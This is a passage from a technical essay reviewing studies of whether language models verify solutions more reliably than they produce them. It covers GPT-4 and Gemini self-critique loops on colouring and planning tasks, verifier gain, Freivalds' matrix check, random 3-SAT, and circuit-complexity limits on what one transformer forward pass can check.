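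Asking GPT-4 for an explanation before the verdict changed the results less than one might expect. The original planning prompts asked for the verdict first. When the researchers reversed the order, without asking GPT-4 to think step by step, its false rejection rate on Blocksworld fell from 15.5% to 8.4%, but its false acceptance rate rose from 18.6% to 22%. On Mystery Blocksworld, the false rejection rate stayed at 96%.

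### The loop experiment

Both papers also used GPT-4's verdicts in a self-critique loop. Each new prompt included all previous solutions and criticisms, and the loop ended when GPT-4 accepted its own solution in a separate query or after 15 further rounds. For comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-4 as the critic with a sound external checker, which in some runs returned only a yes or no and in others also identified the first error. They also tested GPT-4 without feedback by sampling 15 separate answers to the same prompt and using the checker to pick out a valid one, if there was one.

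The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved on each task.

| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks | GPT-4 checks step by step | Program says yes or no | Program names first error | 15 samples and program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 32 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 0 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 53 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

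Self-critique cut the colouring score from 16% to 2% (1% in the 2023 paper). Yes-or-no verdicts from the program raised it to 38%. Plain sampling, with the program checking the answers, reached 40%, or 44% with 25 samples. The test used only 100 graphs, so the differences among 38%, 40% and 44% mean little.

In 2023, Stechly and colleagues traced how the loop lost correct answers. GPT-4 produced a valid colouring at some point in 40 of the 100 loops, but its own check never accepted one. In 39 of those loops, it reported clashes that did not exist. In the other, the valid colouring came after the rounds had run out, so it became the final answer by default. Only four loops ended because GPT-4 approved a colouring, and all four colourings were wrong.

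If the checker rejects nearly everything, the loop returns its last attempt, and GPT-4's last attempts were worse than its first. The researchers leave open whether false criticism spoiled the later attempts or correct colourings tend to come early. But they found that GPT-4 followed criticism whether or not it was true. When the program reported a real clash, GPT-4 gave the two vertices different colours in 94% of cases, and it changed the colours just as often when the researchers had the program report a clash on an edge that had none.

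The content of the criticism made little difference to the colouring score, though. When GPT-4 wrote the criticism, invented edges included, but the sound checker decided when to stop, the score was again 40%. The loop needed a reliable signal to stop. The later paper reports "very little difference" between kinds of feedback across all its tasks, but its Blocksworld figures contradict this. Naming the first error there raised the score from 60% to 87%, an increase that chance doesn't easily explain.

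In the Game of 24, self-critique lowered GPT-4's score from 5% to 3%, even though its verdicts on the test set were informative. The source of the wrong expressions partly explains this. The paper's counts imply that GPT-4 accepted 35% of the wrong expressions it had written itself (25 of 71) but about 10% of the altered and random ones (295 of 3,000), assuming none of those happened to equal 24. At 5% accuracy, wrong answers outnumber right ones by nineteen to one, so a checker that accepts a third of the wrong ones will usually stop the loop on a wrong answer.

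The test set also poorly predicted the results of the step-by-step loop on colouring. GPT-4 accepted 40% of the valid colourings in the test. At that rate, it should have accepted about six of its 16 correct first answers on the first check, assuming the first answers were the same in both runs, but the loop ended with no correct colourings. Error rates on a prepared set of solutions, most of them made by a program, may therefore be of little use in predicting a model's verdicts on its own attempts.

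### One model, small graphs and short replies

All these figures are for one model, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which predates models trained to write long chains of thought. The gain from step-by-step prompts suggests that room to reason matters a lot, and the first colouring prompt gave the model almost none when it accepted a colouring.

The failure is more striking because the graphs were small, so input length can't explain it. But the tests covered only a narrow range of sizes, so they don't show how error rates grow as a check gets longer. Anyone applying the results to larger problems would need to know this.

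The prompt is also slightly ambiguous. It asks whether the colouring is "correct" and, if it isn't, for vertices of the same colour that share an edge. The 100 colourings with a surplus colour have no such vertices, so a careful reader could reasonably call them correct, though they were scored as invalid. This might explain some of the 25 invalid colourings that GPT-4 accepted, but it can't explain the 113 valid ones it rejected.

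### Checking a plan action by action

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), a later study of planning, reached a far more favourable result with different models and a different prompt. It mainly used an October 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. As in the GPT-4 experiments, one model both proposed and checked the plans, with no outside help during the loop. VAL scored only the final plan.

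The checking prompt contains the rules of the domain in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. For each action, Gemini must look up the preconditions, decide whether they hold, apply the action and write out the resulting state. It must include every step and end with a verdict that the plan is correct, is wrong or does not reach the goal. In the published logs, Gemini records which facts are true after every move, such as which block the hand is holding and which blocks have nothing on them. If it finds a fault, the plan and the criticism are added to the next prompt, for up to ten rounds.

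The table gives the percentage of problems solved by Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the last column, VAL replaces Gemini as the checker inside the loop. Logistics problems involve delivering packages by truck and plane, and Mini-Grid problems involve steering a robot that uses keys to get through rooms.

| Task | First plan | Gemini checks | VAL checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
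| Blocksworld, 3 to 7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |

On Blocksworld with 3 to 5 blocks, Gemini's own checks produced 86% of the improvement that VAL's did. Taking a majority vote over five runs of each check raised the score to 89.3%. Voting also raised the Mystery Blocksworld score to 37.8%, matching VAL, so the quality of Gemini's plans limited the score on that task. With up to seven blocks, Gemini's checks produced only 63% of the possible improvement.

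On the smaller Blocksworld set, GPT-4o also improved from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma 2, a much smaller open model with 27 billion parameters, did not improve on Blocksworld and gained only a little on Logistics.

Bohnet and colleagues plot the checks' error rates over successive rounds but do not tabulate them, so there are no exact figures to compare with GPT-4's. They report that false rejections were very rare and that the most frequent error was accepting a plan that does not work. In a loop, this kind of checker is better for keeping correct answers, since a valid plan nearly always survives, but each false acceptance ends the loop on a bad plan.

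Much of the gain came from the written procedure. On 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks, the researchers removed parts of the checking prompt one after another:

| Checking prompt | First plan | After the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Without the rules of the domain | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Also without the three numbered steps | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Only a request to check by chain of thought | 56.1% | 57.5% |

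The last prompt let Gemini reason at any length, and the loop gained almost nothing. The number of calls to the model indicates that Gemini was accepting wrong plans. Each problem needs at least two calls, one for a plan and one for a check, and a loop that uses all its rounds needs about 20 more. The 1,000 problems took about 3,400 calls, so at most about 70 loops can have run out of rounds. But 425 problems ended with a wrong plan, so Gemini must have accepted the wrong plan in at least 350 of them.

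This bears on the premise that a trained model can easily do any check that a Turing machine can do quickly. Gemini did the check fairly reliably when the prompt spelled out the procedure, but it did not reliably come up with the procedure on its own, even for a simple, well-known puzzle. Lacking the rules of Blocksworld seems to have been less of a problem, since removing them lowered the score by only five points, perhaps because Gemini had already learned them in training.

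A rerun by Bohnet and colleagues helps show how much of the difference from the GPT-4 results is due to the model and how much to the prompt. They tested Gemini on the smaller Blocksworld problems with the GPT-4 study's templates and a single worked example. In plain English the score moved from 18.5% to 19.2%, a change within the margin of error, and with a request for step-by-step checking it rose from 20.3% to 29.7%. In PDDL it rose from 40.3% to 47.3% without that request and from 39.2% to 65.0% with it. Gemini, the newer model, thus gained much less with the old prompts than with the new ones. GPT-4 had gained 15 points on Blocksworld in plain English, so these results don't suggest that Gemini was the better checker when the prompts were alike.

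These experiments measure how often the loop ends in a valid plan, which depends on how well the model repairs a plan after criticism as well as how well it checks one. They do not test graph colouring. Checking a plan means going through a short list of actions in order, and Gemini wrote down the current state at every step. None of the studies in this group gave a model an equally explicit procedure for going through the edges of a graph.

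### Current models

The evidence on newer models is better for solving than for checking. GPT-4 solved 4% of its Mystery Blocksworld problems. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% on average across four sets of planning problems, including Mystery Blocksworld, without any added planning software. GPT-5.4 did much worse in the same tests unless it had the help of the paper's system. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) covers GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others. Each model gets one attempt per problem, and a plan counts as a solution if a program, VAL, accepts it, so the models do none of the checking.

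A model that writes valid plans 97% of the time must somehow track preconditions and positions, which is most of what checking a plan requires. It would be surprising if such a model still rejected 97% of valid Mystery plans. But this is an inference from solving to checking, and it doesn't establish how often the model accepts invalid plans or rejects valid ones.

A limited search found no published error rates for current frontier models checking colourings or plans. The search did not cover SAT assignments or Hamiltonian cycles (round trips that visit every vertex of a graph once). The next section covers two related studies, one comparing 37 models to see whether they are better at checking solutions than at finding them, and one testing whether models use a SAT assignment given in the prompt.

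Developers continue to build systems that rely on such checks. *Lyria* (2025), which combines a language model with a genetic algorithm, prompts a model to list every clash in a graph colouring. The prompt gives the graph as a grid of "y" and "n" entries, one for each pair of vertices, instead of a list of edges. Testing a current model on a few hundred small graphs, with a ten-line program to check its answers, could show whether it still reports nonexistent edges in either format.

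## Whether checking beats solving, and whether the verdict is used

Suppose a model can colour the five-vertex graph and, when asked to judge the invalid colouring, can spot the clash at BD. Someone then asks it for a 3-colouring and mentions that a colleague suggests the invalid one. The model may check the suggestion and reject it, or it may give it as the answer without checking. How well a model solves, how well it checks and how much its verdicts change its answers are therefore separate quantities, and we can learn little about the other two by measuring one.

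The argument from NP concerns solving and checking, but its last premise, that easier checking leads to better answers, also depends on how the verdict affects the answer. In the self-critique loops of the previous section, a program read each verdict and decided whether to stop. A model that gets a suggestion from a user or a software tool has to start the check itself and then act on the result.

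### What a checker adds to a solver

The simplest way to combine a solver with a checker is rejection sampling: draw answers from the solver until the checker accepts one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure the benefit by verifier gain, which is the precision of the checker (the share of accepted answers that are right) minus the solver's own accuracy. If the solver is right with probability $p$, and the checker accepts a share $a$ of right answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones, then

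$$\text{precision} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}, \qquad \text{gain} = \text{precision} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

Suppose a solver has 40% accuracy and a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 32 of the 40 right ones and 12 of the 60 wrong ones. So 32 of the 44 accepted answers are right, a precision of 73%, which is 33 points above the solver's accuracy.

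The gain is positive whenever $a$ is larger than $b$, so a positive gain doesn't show that a model checks better than it solves, or even that it checks well. The gain depends on $a$ and $b$ only through their ratio. A checker that accepts 8% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones also gains 33 points, although the loop then needs about 23 draws for each acceptance instead of 2.3. GPT-4 was slightly more likely to accept an invalid colouring than a valid one, so its gain on colouring would be negative.

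The same checker also looks better or worse depending on the solver:

| Solver's accuracy | Precision with the 80%/20% checker | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 12 points |
| 40% | 73% | 33 points |
| 80% | 94% | 14 points |
| 95% | 99% | 4 points |

A comparison of gains across tasks is thus partly a comparison of how hard the tasks are to solve.

Precision measured over all questions can overstate the gain from rejection sampling when some questions are much harder than others. Suppose the solver is right 99% of the time on half of the questions and 1% of the time on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 50%. Over all questions together, the 80%/20% checker has a precision of 80%, which is 30 points higher. But rejection sampling works on one question at a time. On a hard question, the checker will almost always accept a wrong answer before a right one, so the loop ends on a right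 answer only 4% of the time. Overall accuracy rises to 52%. A system that gave one answer per question, and left the question blank if the checker rejected it, would be right on 80% of the questions it answered.

Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 144 solver-checker pairs, with up to ten draws per question. Predicted and actual gains correlated, more strongly with ten draws than with three. This is good support for using verifier gain to rank pairs, but a correlation doesn't show whether the predicted gains are the right size.

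### Models that check their own work

The main study covers 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Some are base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Three of the nine benchmarks are synthetic: 3SAT, Sudoku and matrix multiplication. GSM8K and AIME contain school and competition mathematics, and the other four (CSQA, GPQA and two parts of MMLU) test common sense and specialist knowledge. The checker reads the question and the proposed answer, then writes a chain of thought before its verdict.

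For the 21 models with assistant training, gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, a little larger when it checked another model of its family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. Better solvers did not gain more from checking themselves. They accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers than weaker solvers did, and a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other families. GPT-4 had the opposite fault in the colouring experiments, where it rejected correct answers.

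Lu and colleagues suggest that the stronger models already check while they solve. They searched the solvers' outputs for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This is a crude measure, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything. If a model catches some of its mistakes before it answers, the remaining ones are those its checks missed, and the same model will tend to miss them again on a second pass. The imaginary checker that overlooked the edge DE is an extreme example of this problem.

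The comparison of base and assistant versions fits this account. Further training made the Qwen3 models much better solvers, but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Their gain from self-checking fell, while their gain from checking answers from other model families rose. So a near-zero gain from self-checking is poor evidence that a model checks badly. The solving score may already include the benefit of checking, in which case a solving prompt and a checking prompt do not measure two separate abilities.

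More generally, the more alike two models' solutions were, the more of the solver's wrong answers the checker accepted (a later section covers correlated errors). All of these models are small by the standards of 2026. The researchers capped each output at 8,192 tokens and discarded outputs without a final answer, which probably removed some long, unfinished chains.

### High-gain tasks, and a shortcut for matrix products

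On four of the nine benchmarks (AIME, GSM8K, 3SAT and Sudoku), checking accuracy was high relative to solving accuracy, and gains were larger whether models checked themselves, their family or other families. Gains were low on matrix multiplication and the four benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. Lu and colleagues plot the gains for each task without printing the values, so the size of the difference is hard to state exactly.

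For the synthetic tasks, they explain this by complexity. They write that Sudoku and 3SAT take exponential time to solve and polynomial time to check, while checking a matrix product "offers no such shortcut". But the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a well-known shortcut for checking matrix products in the 1970s.

Suppose somebody claims that the product of two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$ is $C$. The schoolbook method of computing $AB$ takes about $n^3$ multiplications. Freivalds' check avoids computing it:

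1. Pick a vector $x$ of $n$ entries, each 0 or 1 at random.
2. Compute $Bx$, and multiply the result by $A$ to get $A(Bx)$.
3. Compute $Cx$.
4. Accept $C$ if the two results are equal, and reject it otherwise.

Each of the three products of a matrix and a vector takes about $n^2$ steps. If $C$ is right, the results always agree. If $C$ is wrong, the matrix $D = AB - C$ has some nonzero entry $d$, say in column $j$. With every entry of $x$ except $x_j$ fixed, the entry of $Dx$ in the row containing $d$ is $s + d\,x_j$ for some fixed number $s$. Since $d$ isn't zero, this is zero for at most one of the two possible values of $x_j$, so the check misses a wrong $C$ with probability at most one half. Repeating the check with twenty independent vectors reduces this to less than one in a million. For $n = 1{,}000$, a round takes about three million steps, compared with a billion multiplications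 for the full product.

Here is a small example with $n = 3$:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&2&0\\ 3&1&1\\ 0&2&4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 2&1&3\\ 0&1&1\\ 1&2&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $x = (1, 0, 1)$, $Bx$ is $(5, 1, 1)$ and $A(Bx)$ is $(7, 17, 6)$. The top row of the correct product is 2, 3, 5, and its first and third entries also add up to 7. If a solver wrote 6 instead of 5, the sum would be 8 and the check would catch the error. If the solver wrote 4 instead of 3, the check would miss the error because the second entry of $x$ is 0.

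The matrices in Lu and colleagues' tests are all 4 by 4, so a full product takes 64 multiplications. One round of Freivalds' check takes 16, since multiplying by a vector of zeros and ones requires only addition. Four rounds take as many multiplications as the full product and would still miss a single wrong entry one time in sixteen, so Freivalds' guarantee isn't very useful at this size. But a cruder version with $x = (1, 1, 1, 1)$, which compares row sums, catches every single-entry mistake with 16 multiplications. It fails only when the mistakes within each affected row cancel out. Lu and colleagues' statement is therefore wrong for large matrices and too strong even for 4 by 4 ones.

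The NP part of their explanation has a worse problem, which is that the puzzles are too small. Each 3SAT formula has 2 to 8 variables and 2 to 8 clauses. A random assignment satisfies a random clause on three different variables with probability 7/8, so it satisfies five such clauses about 51% of the time. In the sample formula they print, all six clauses contain d without a negation, so setting d to true satisfies the formula. The Sudokus have only 12 empty cells out of 81. At these sizes, the gap that complexity theory describes between solving and checking is very small, and it is hard to see how it could have produced the larger gains.

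A more basic mismatch is that verifier gain ignores how much computation checking takes. A checker with no shortcut can recompute the product and compare. Two independent calculations will rarely produce the same 16 numbers if one of them is wrong, so this checker would have a false acceptance rate near zero and a precision near 100%. The 64 multiplications should also fit within 8,192 tokens. If the gain was low anyway, the cause must be something other than the lack of a shortcut. The solvers may have been so accurate that there was little left to gain, or the checkers may have followed the proposed matrix instead of recomputing it.

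The format of the answers may explain more than complexity does. CSQA, GPQA and MMLU are multiple-choice benchmarks, so a checker that works out its own answer will often choose the same wrong option as the solver. GSM8K and AIME ask for numbers, which makes shared errors rarer. Nobody in the study tested this guess, and matrix products don't fit it. For the knowledge benchmarks, Lu and colleagues suggest instead that judging an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. That is plausible for hard science questions, although Davidson and colleagues found that models could recognise an invented fact before they could recall it.

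A model benefits from a shortcut only if it uses it. A low gain on matrix products would not show whether the models had tried row sums or random vectors. One could find out by reading their chains of thought, or by writing Freivalds' check into the prompt and seeing whether the error rates fall. Gemini's results on Blocksworld suggest that including the check might help a lot, since most of its gain disappeared when the researchers removed the written procedure.

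### Random formulas that are harder to solve but not to check

To test the asymmetry, an experimenter needs problems that get harder to solve while the check stays the same. Random 3-SAT comes close to this. Each formula has $m$ randomly drawn clauses over a fixed number of variables $n$. When the ratio $m/n$ is low, nearly every formula has a satisfying assignment, and when it is high, almost none does. For large $n$, the change is abrupt and happens at a ratio of about 4.267.

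A simple count shows why such a change must occur. Each of the $2^n$ assignments satisfies all $m$ clauses with probability $(7/8)^m$, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is $2^n (7/8)^m$. This falls below 1 when $m/n$ exceeds about 5.19. The true threshold is lower because a few formulas with very many solutions keep the average above 1 after most formulas have none.

Solving is hardest near the threshold. With few clauses, there are many solutions for a solver to find. When there are many clauses, the solver reaches contradictions early and can abandon branches of the search. In between, solutions are scarce and a bad choice may only show up many steps later. Checking an assignment always takes one pass through the clauses, with at most three lookups in each, so its difficulty does not peak near the threshold.

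Checking takes longer as clauses are added, but an experimenter can remove that difference by fixing the number of clauses and varying the number of variables. A formula with 427 clauses has a clause-to-variable ratio of 4.27 with 100 variables and 3.0 with 142. Both formulas take the same number of steps to check, but the first is much harder to solve. A model that checks by going through the clauses should have about the same error rates on both, while one that tries to solve the formula and then compares should do worse on the first, which is near the threshold.

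Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, ran the solving half of this experiment. They gave GPT-4 Turbo and five other models random formulas, either as lists of integers or as a puzzle about ordering food for people with different tastes. When GPT-4 had to supply an assignment, its accuracy fell to about 10% near the threshold and was much higher on either side. They checked the answers with MiniSAT, a conventional solver, so the main results don't include error rates for models as checkers. When GPT-4 only had to translate the puzzle into a formula for MiniSAT, accuracy was close to 100% throughout.

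Hazra and colleagues conclude that language models exploit statistical features of the easy formulas and cannot reason. The small size of the formulas makes this hard to sustain. None had more than ten variables, so each had at most 1,024 possible assignments. By the count above, a formula with ten variables and 43 clauses has only about three solutions on average. GPT-4's accuracy rose with the share of assignments that satisfied the formula, in both the hard and easy regions, so the drop may show that it had trouble finding rare solutions, but not much about deep search. The model also dates from 2023, so the 10% figure is of historical interest.

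### Assignments that models reject and then adopt

In a more recent study, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) used random 3-SAT to measure solving, checking and use on the same formulas. They tested twelve open models with up to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families. In a solving trial, the model sees only the formula. In a checking trial, it also sees an assignment and judges it. In a use trial, the same assignment appears in a sentence from the user or as tool output, and the model must answer the original problem. Each kind of trial has its own prompt. The SAT experiment alone includes about three million use trials.

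When the supplied assignment violated the formula, the models gave it as their answer in 93% to 100% of trials. Most of the formulas had several solutions, so a model that spotted the fault could have offered a different assignment, but the models almost never did. Ministral-3B, the weakest solver, adopted the assignment about equally often regardless of how many clauses it violated and whether it came from a tool (99.8%) or a user (99.0%).

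The table shows how often each model rejected violating assignments when asked to judge them, and how often it then adopted the ones it had rejected. The model had to reply with a single word in one set of checking trials and could write out its working in the other.

| Model | Rejected, one-word reply | Rejected, with working | Adopted after rejection with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 72.8% | 95.7% |
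| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.2% | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 97.1% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.8% | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.7% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.1% | 90.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Ministral-3B | 99.7% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 29.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
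| Ministral-14B | 0.3% | 99.5% | 93.0% |

The one-word answers mostly reflect each model's tendency to accept or reject regardless of the assignment. Llama-3.1-8B accepted every violating assignment and Ministral-3B rejected nearly all of them, but when valid assignments were included, ten of the twelve models did no better than chance. The results with working look far better, but those trials contained only violating assignments, so the false rejection rate is unknown. This is a serious gap because false rejection was GPT-4's major weakness on colourings.

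Kawada and Kellis therefore rely on another test, in which models judge clauses rather than whole assignments and some of the cases are valid. They average the acceptance rate on valid cases with the rejection rate on invalid ones, so guessing scores 50%. Eleven models scored between 67% and 100%, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 53%. Ministral-3B solved only 2.6% of the formulas but was clearly better than chance at judging clauses. This is some evidence that models are better at checking than solving on an NP-complete problem, although a model that judges single clauses fairly well may still fail when it has to judge all of them correctly.

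When a model adopts an assignment it has rejected, the rejection comes from a separate trial. The model had no earlier verdict in its prompt when it gave its answer, and it may never have run the check. The abstract's phrase "even after internally verifying their invalidity" suggests that the model finds the fault and ignores it, which separate trials can't establish. The SAT results show that models able to reject an assignment don't reliably do so unless asked. A self-critique loop prompts the model to check, and a program can then discard whatever the model rejects, so these adoption rates don't carry over to such loops. They are more relevant to an agent that receives results from tools or other agents and decides for itself what to pass on.

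Similar experiments in physics and molecular biology support the view that the models mostly skip the check. In the use trials, the models could write up to 4,096 tokens of working, but for ten of the twelve the median was 33 or fewer. Gemma-4-31B was the exception. It adopted 93% of wrong suggestions when it had to reply briefly, but when it could write more, it adopted them in 45% of the trials where it wrote least and 21% of those where it wrote most. A verdict also mattered more where the check was very easy. When the task was to find the reverse complement of a DNA sequence, which means reading the sequence backwards and swapping A with T and C with G, a model's ability to reject a wrong suggestion measurably reduced how often it adopted one.

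Being able to solve a problem did not reliably protect models from wrong suggestions. In one group of arithmetic problems that the models could usually solve, a slightly wrong suggestion cut the share of correct answers from 76% to 22%. Models were most likely to accept their own typical mistakes. Gemma-4-31B accepted its most common wrong answer to a problem 65% of the time, but accepted comparable wrong answers that it had not produced only 6% of the time. This matches Lu and colleagues' finding that checkers are too lenient towards solutions that resemble their own.

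Some evidence from inside the networks does favour the stronger reading, in which a model detects a fault but doesn't use that information. It comes from arithmetic, where the last digit gives a quick test. The answer to 4 × 28 + 15 must end in 7, because 4 × 8 ends in 2 and 2 + 5 is 7. A suggestion of 138 must therefore be wrong. A suggestion of 137 passes the test but is also wrong, since the answer is 127. Kawada and Kellis trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to distinguish suggestions with the right last digit from those without. It scored 0.84 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.75 on Gemma-4-E4B, where guessing would score about 0.5. They then pushed each network's activity along the direction the probe had found. As they pushed harder, Gemma's acceptance of suggestions rose from 37% to 53%, while Llama's hardly changed. So Llama contained information about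 the last digit, but changing it had little effect on the answer. However, a probe can pick up a pattern that the network doesn't use as a test, and the experiment doesn't extend to SAT.

In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B's verdict on a suggested value depended on the answer it had already given. The researchers supplied wrong values for 60 arithmetic problems and asked the model to judge them before and after it answered. Beforehand, it labeled 58 of the values correct. It then gave 28 of them as its own answers, and afterwards labeled 29 correct. When the researchers altered its internal state so that it adopted none of the values, it then labeled all 60 incorrect. If a user asks such a model for its answer and then for its opinion of a suggestion, the opinion may only restate the answer.

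## Ease as computation: what one forward pass or a chain of thought can check

In the colouring experiments, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct colouring, and the prompt left it almost no room for intermediate steps before accepting one. One possible cause is that a single forward pass cannot do the check, whatever the network's weights. Circuit complexity, the branch of complexity theory that studies networks of logic gates, offers a way to test this explanation because it measures how many steps of a computation must be done one after another.

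### A forward pass is a shallow circuit

A circuit turns input bits into an output bit through gates wired together without loops. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't lie on a common path can work at the same time, so depth corresponds to running time on hardware that can run any number of gates at once.

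A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. TC0 is the class of problems solved by families whose size grows polynomially with $n$ and whose depth stays constant. Their gates, which include majority gates, may take any number of inputs. Without majority gates the class shrinks to AC0, whose circuits cannot count the 1s in a long input or even determine whether their number is odd.

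A transformer has a similar shape. In each layer, every position $i$ computes a query vector $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then collects a weighted average of the values at the positions $j$ that it can see (leaving out a constant scaling factor):

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_l e^{q_i \cdot k_l}}.$$

A layer usually runs several copies of attention, called heads, in parallel. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately.

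Suppose every number in this calculation has about $\log n$ bits. An operation on a few such numbers has only polynomially many possible inputs, so a constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can compute it by table lookup. Averaging over up to $n$ positions requires counting, which majority gates can do. A constant-depth circuit can therefore compute each layer, and also a stack of a fixed number of layers.

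Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC0. Logarithmic precision lets a position store the address of any other position, which takes 17 bits in a context of 100,000 tokens. They also assume that the feed-forward networks need little memory to compute.

In practice, models store numbers in 16 or 32 bits however long the input is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that using a constant number of bits tightens the bound from TC0 to AC0. Both bounds apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal caution that a transformer may easily solve a problem outside TC0 when $n$ is small. Their bound also does not cover models that read their own output.

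### A colouring checker in three layers

These bounds show only what a forward pass cannot do, so showing that it can check a colouring requires building a checker. Suppose the prompt gives the invalid colouring from the first section, in which B and D are both green, followed by the edges of the five-vertex graph.

The first layer combines information that is spread across several tokens. "D green" takes up at least two tokens, so the position of "green" attends one token back and copies the name D. The last token of each edge similarly collects the names of both endpoints. One position now holds "D, green" and another holds "B, D".

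The second layer fetches and compares colours. Every vertex has a code of three numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. At the edge BD, the first head uses the code for B as its query. Every position that holds a colour uses the code of its vertex as its key and the colour as its value.

| Position | Key | Dot product with B's code |
|---|---|---|
| A, red | (+1, +1, +1) | 1 |
| B, green | (+1, +1, −1) | 3 |
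| C, blue | (+1, −1, +1) | −1 |
| D, green | (+1, −1, −1) | 1 |
| E, blue | (−1, +1, +1) | −1 |

If the weights multiply these products by 5, B's position gets more than 99.9% of the attention, so the head brings back "green" almost unmixed. A second head does the same for D. With red, green and blue written as $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, the feed-forward network then computes

$$\text{flag} = \sum_{c} \max(0,\; u_c + v_c - 1),$$

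where $u$ and $v$ are the two colours and $c$ runs over the three coordinates. The flag is 1 if the colours match and 0 if they differ. At BD, the green coordinate gives $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. At CD, the colours are blue and green, and every coordinate gives 0. All six edges go through this step at the same time. (If each head also brings back the name it found, the network can flag an endpoint that has no colour.)

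In the third layer, the last position of the prompt attends to the flags. Flagged positions get a high score and unflagged ones a score of zero, so a single flag is enough to raise the average above one half. For 6,000 positions, a score of 9 suffices, because $e^9$ is about 8,100. The model outputs "invalid" if the average is above one half and "valid" otherwise.

A graph with 6,000 edges needs longer codes and sharper attention, but the check still takes three layers. OLMo 7B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers. A circuit can also do the check without majority gates, by testing every combination of an edge and two coloured vertices in parallel and joining the results with one OR, so the check is in AC0.

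Checking a SAT assignment works in nearly the same way. Each clause has up to three items, so three heads fetch the truth values of its variables. A feed-forward network reverses the value of each negated variable, and the next one computes $\max(0, f_1 + f_2 + f_3 - 2)$, where $f_i$ is 1 if item $i$ is false or missing and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 only if the clause is false. In the SAT version of the five-vertex graph, the clause "(not B-green) or (not D-green)" gets a flag because both variables are true. The last position again checks whether any clause has a flag.

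### What the construction assumes

In most current models, each position can attend only to earlier text, so when the model reaches an edge, it can look up the endpoints' colours only if the colouring came first. Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 the graph first, so the simple construction doesn't work on their prompts. Repeating the edge list after the colouring would fix this, but nobody seems to have tested whether it lowers the false rejection rate.

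Some transformer can do the check in one pass even when the graph comes first. Li and colleagues prove that constant-depth transformers can solve every problem in AC0 with constant precision, and every problem in TC0 with logarithmic precision, if the vectors at each position can grow polynomially with the input length. But their result allows different weights for each input length, so these transformers are less like real models than the three-layer checker is.

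The construction also assumes that the tokeniser keeps vertex names apart and that each name has its own clearly distinct vector. A trained network might represent "vertex 1" and "vertex 11" by similar vectors, and an attention head would then mix their colours.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a chain of reasoning as a path through a directed graph. It proves that checking a proposed path is in TC0, because every step can be tested in parallel and the results combined with one AND. Finding a path is complete for the class NL, which few expect to lie in TC0, although an ordinary computer can find one quickly. So for a single forward pass, checking is probably easier than solving even for some problems well inside P.

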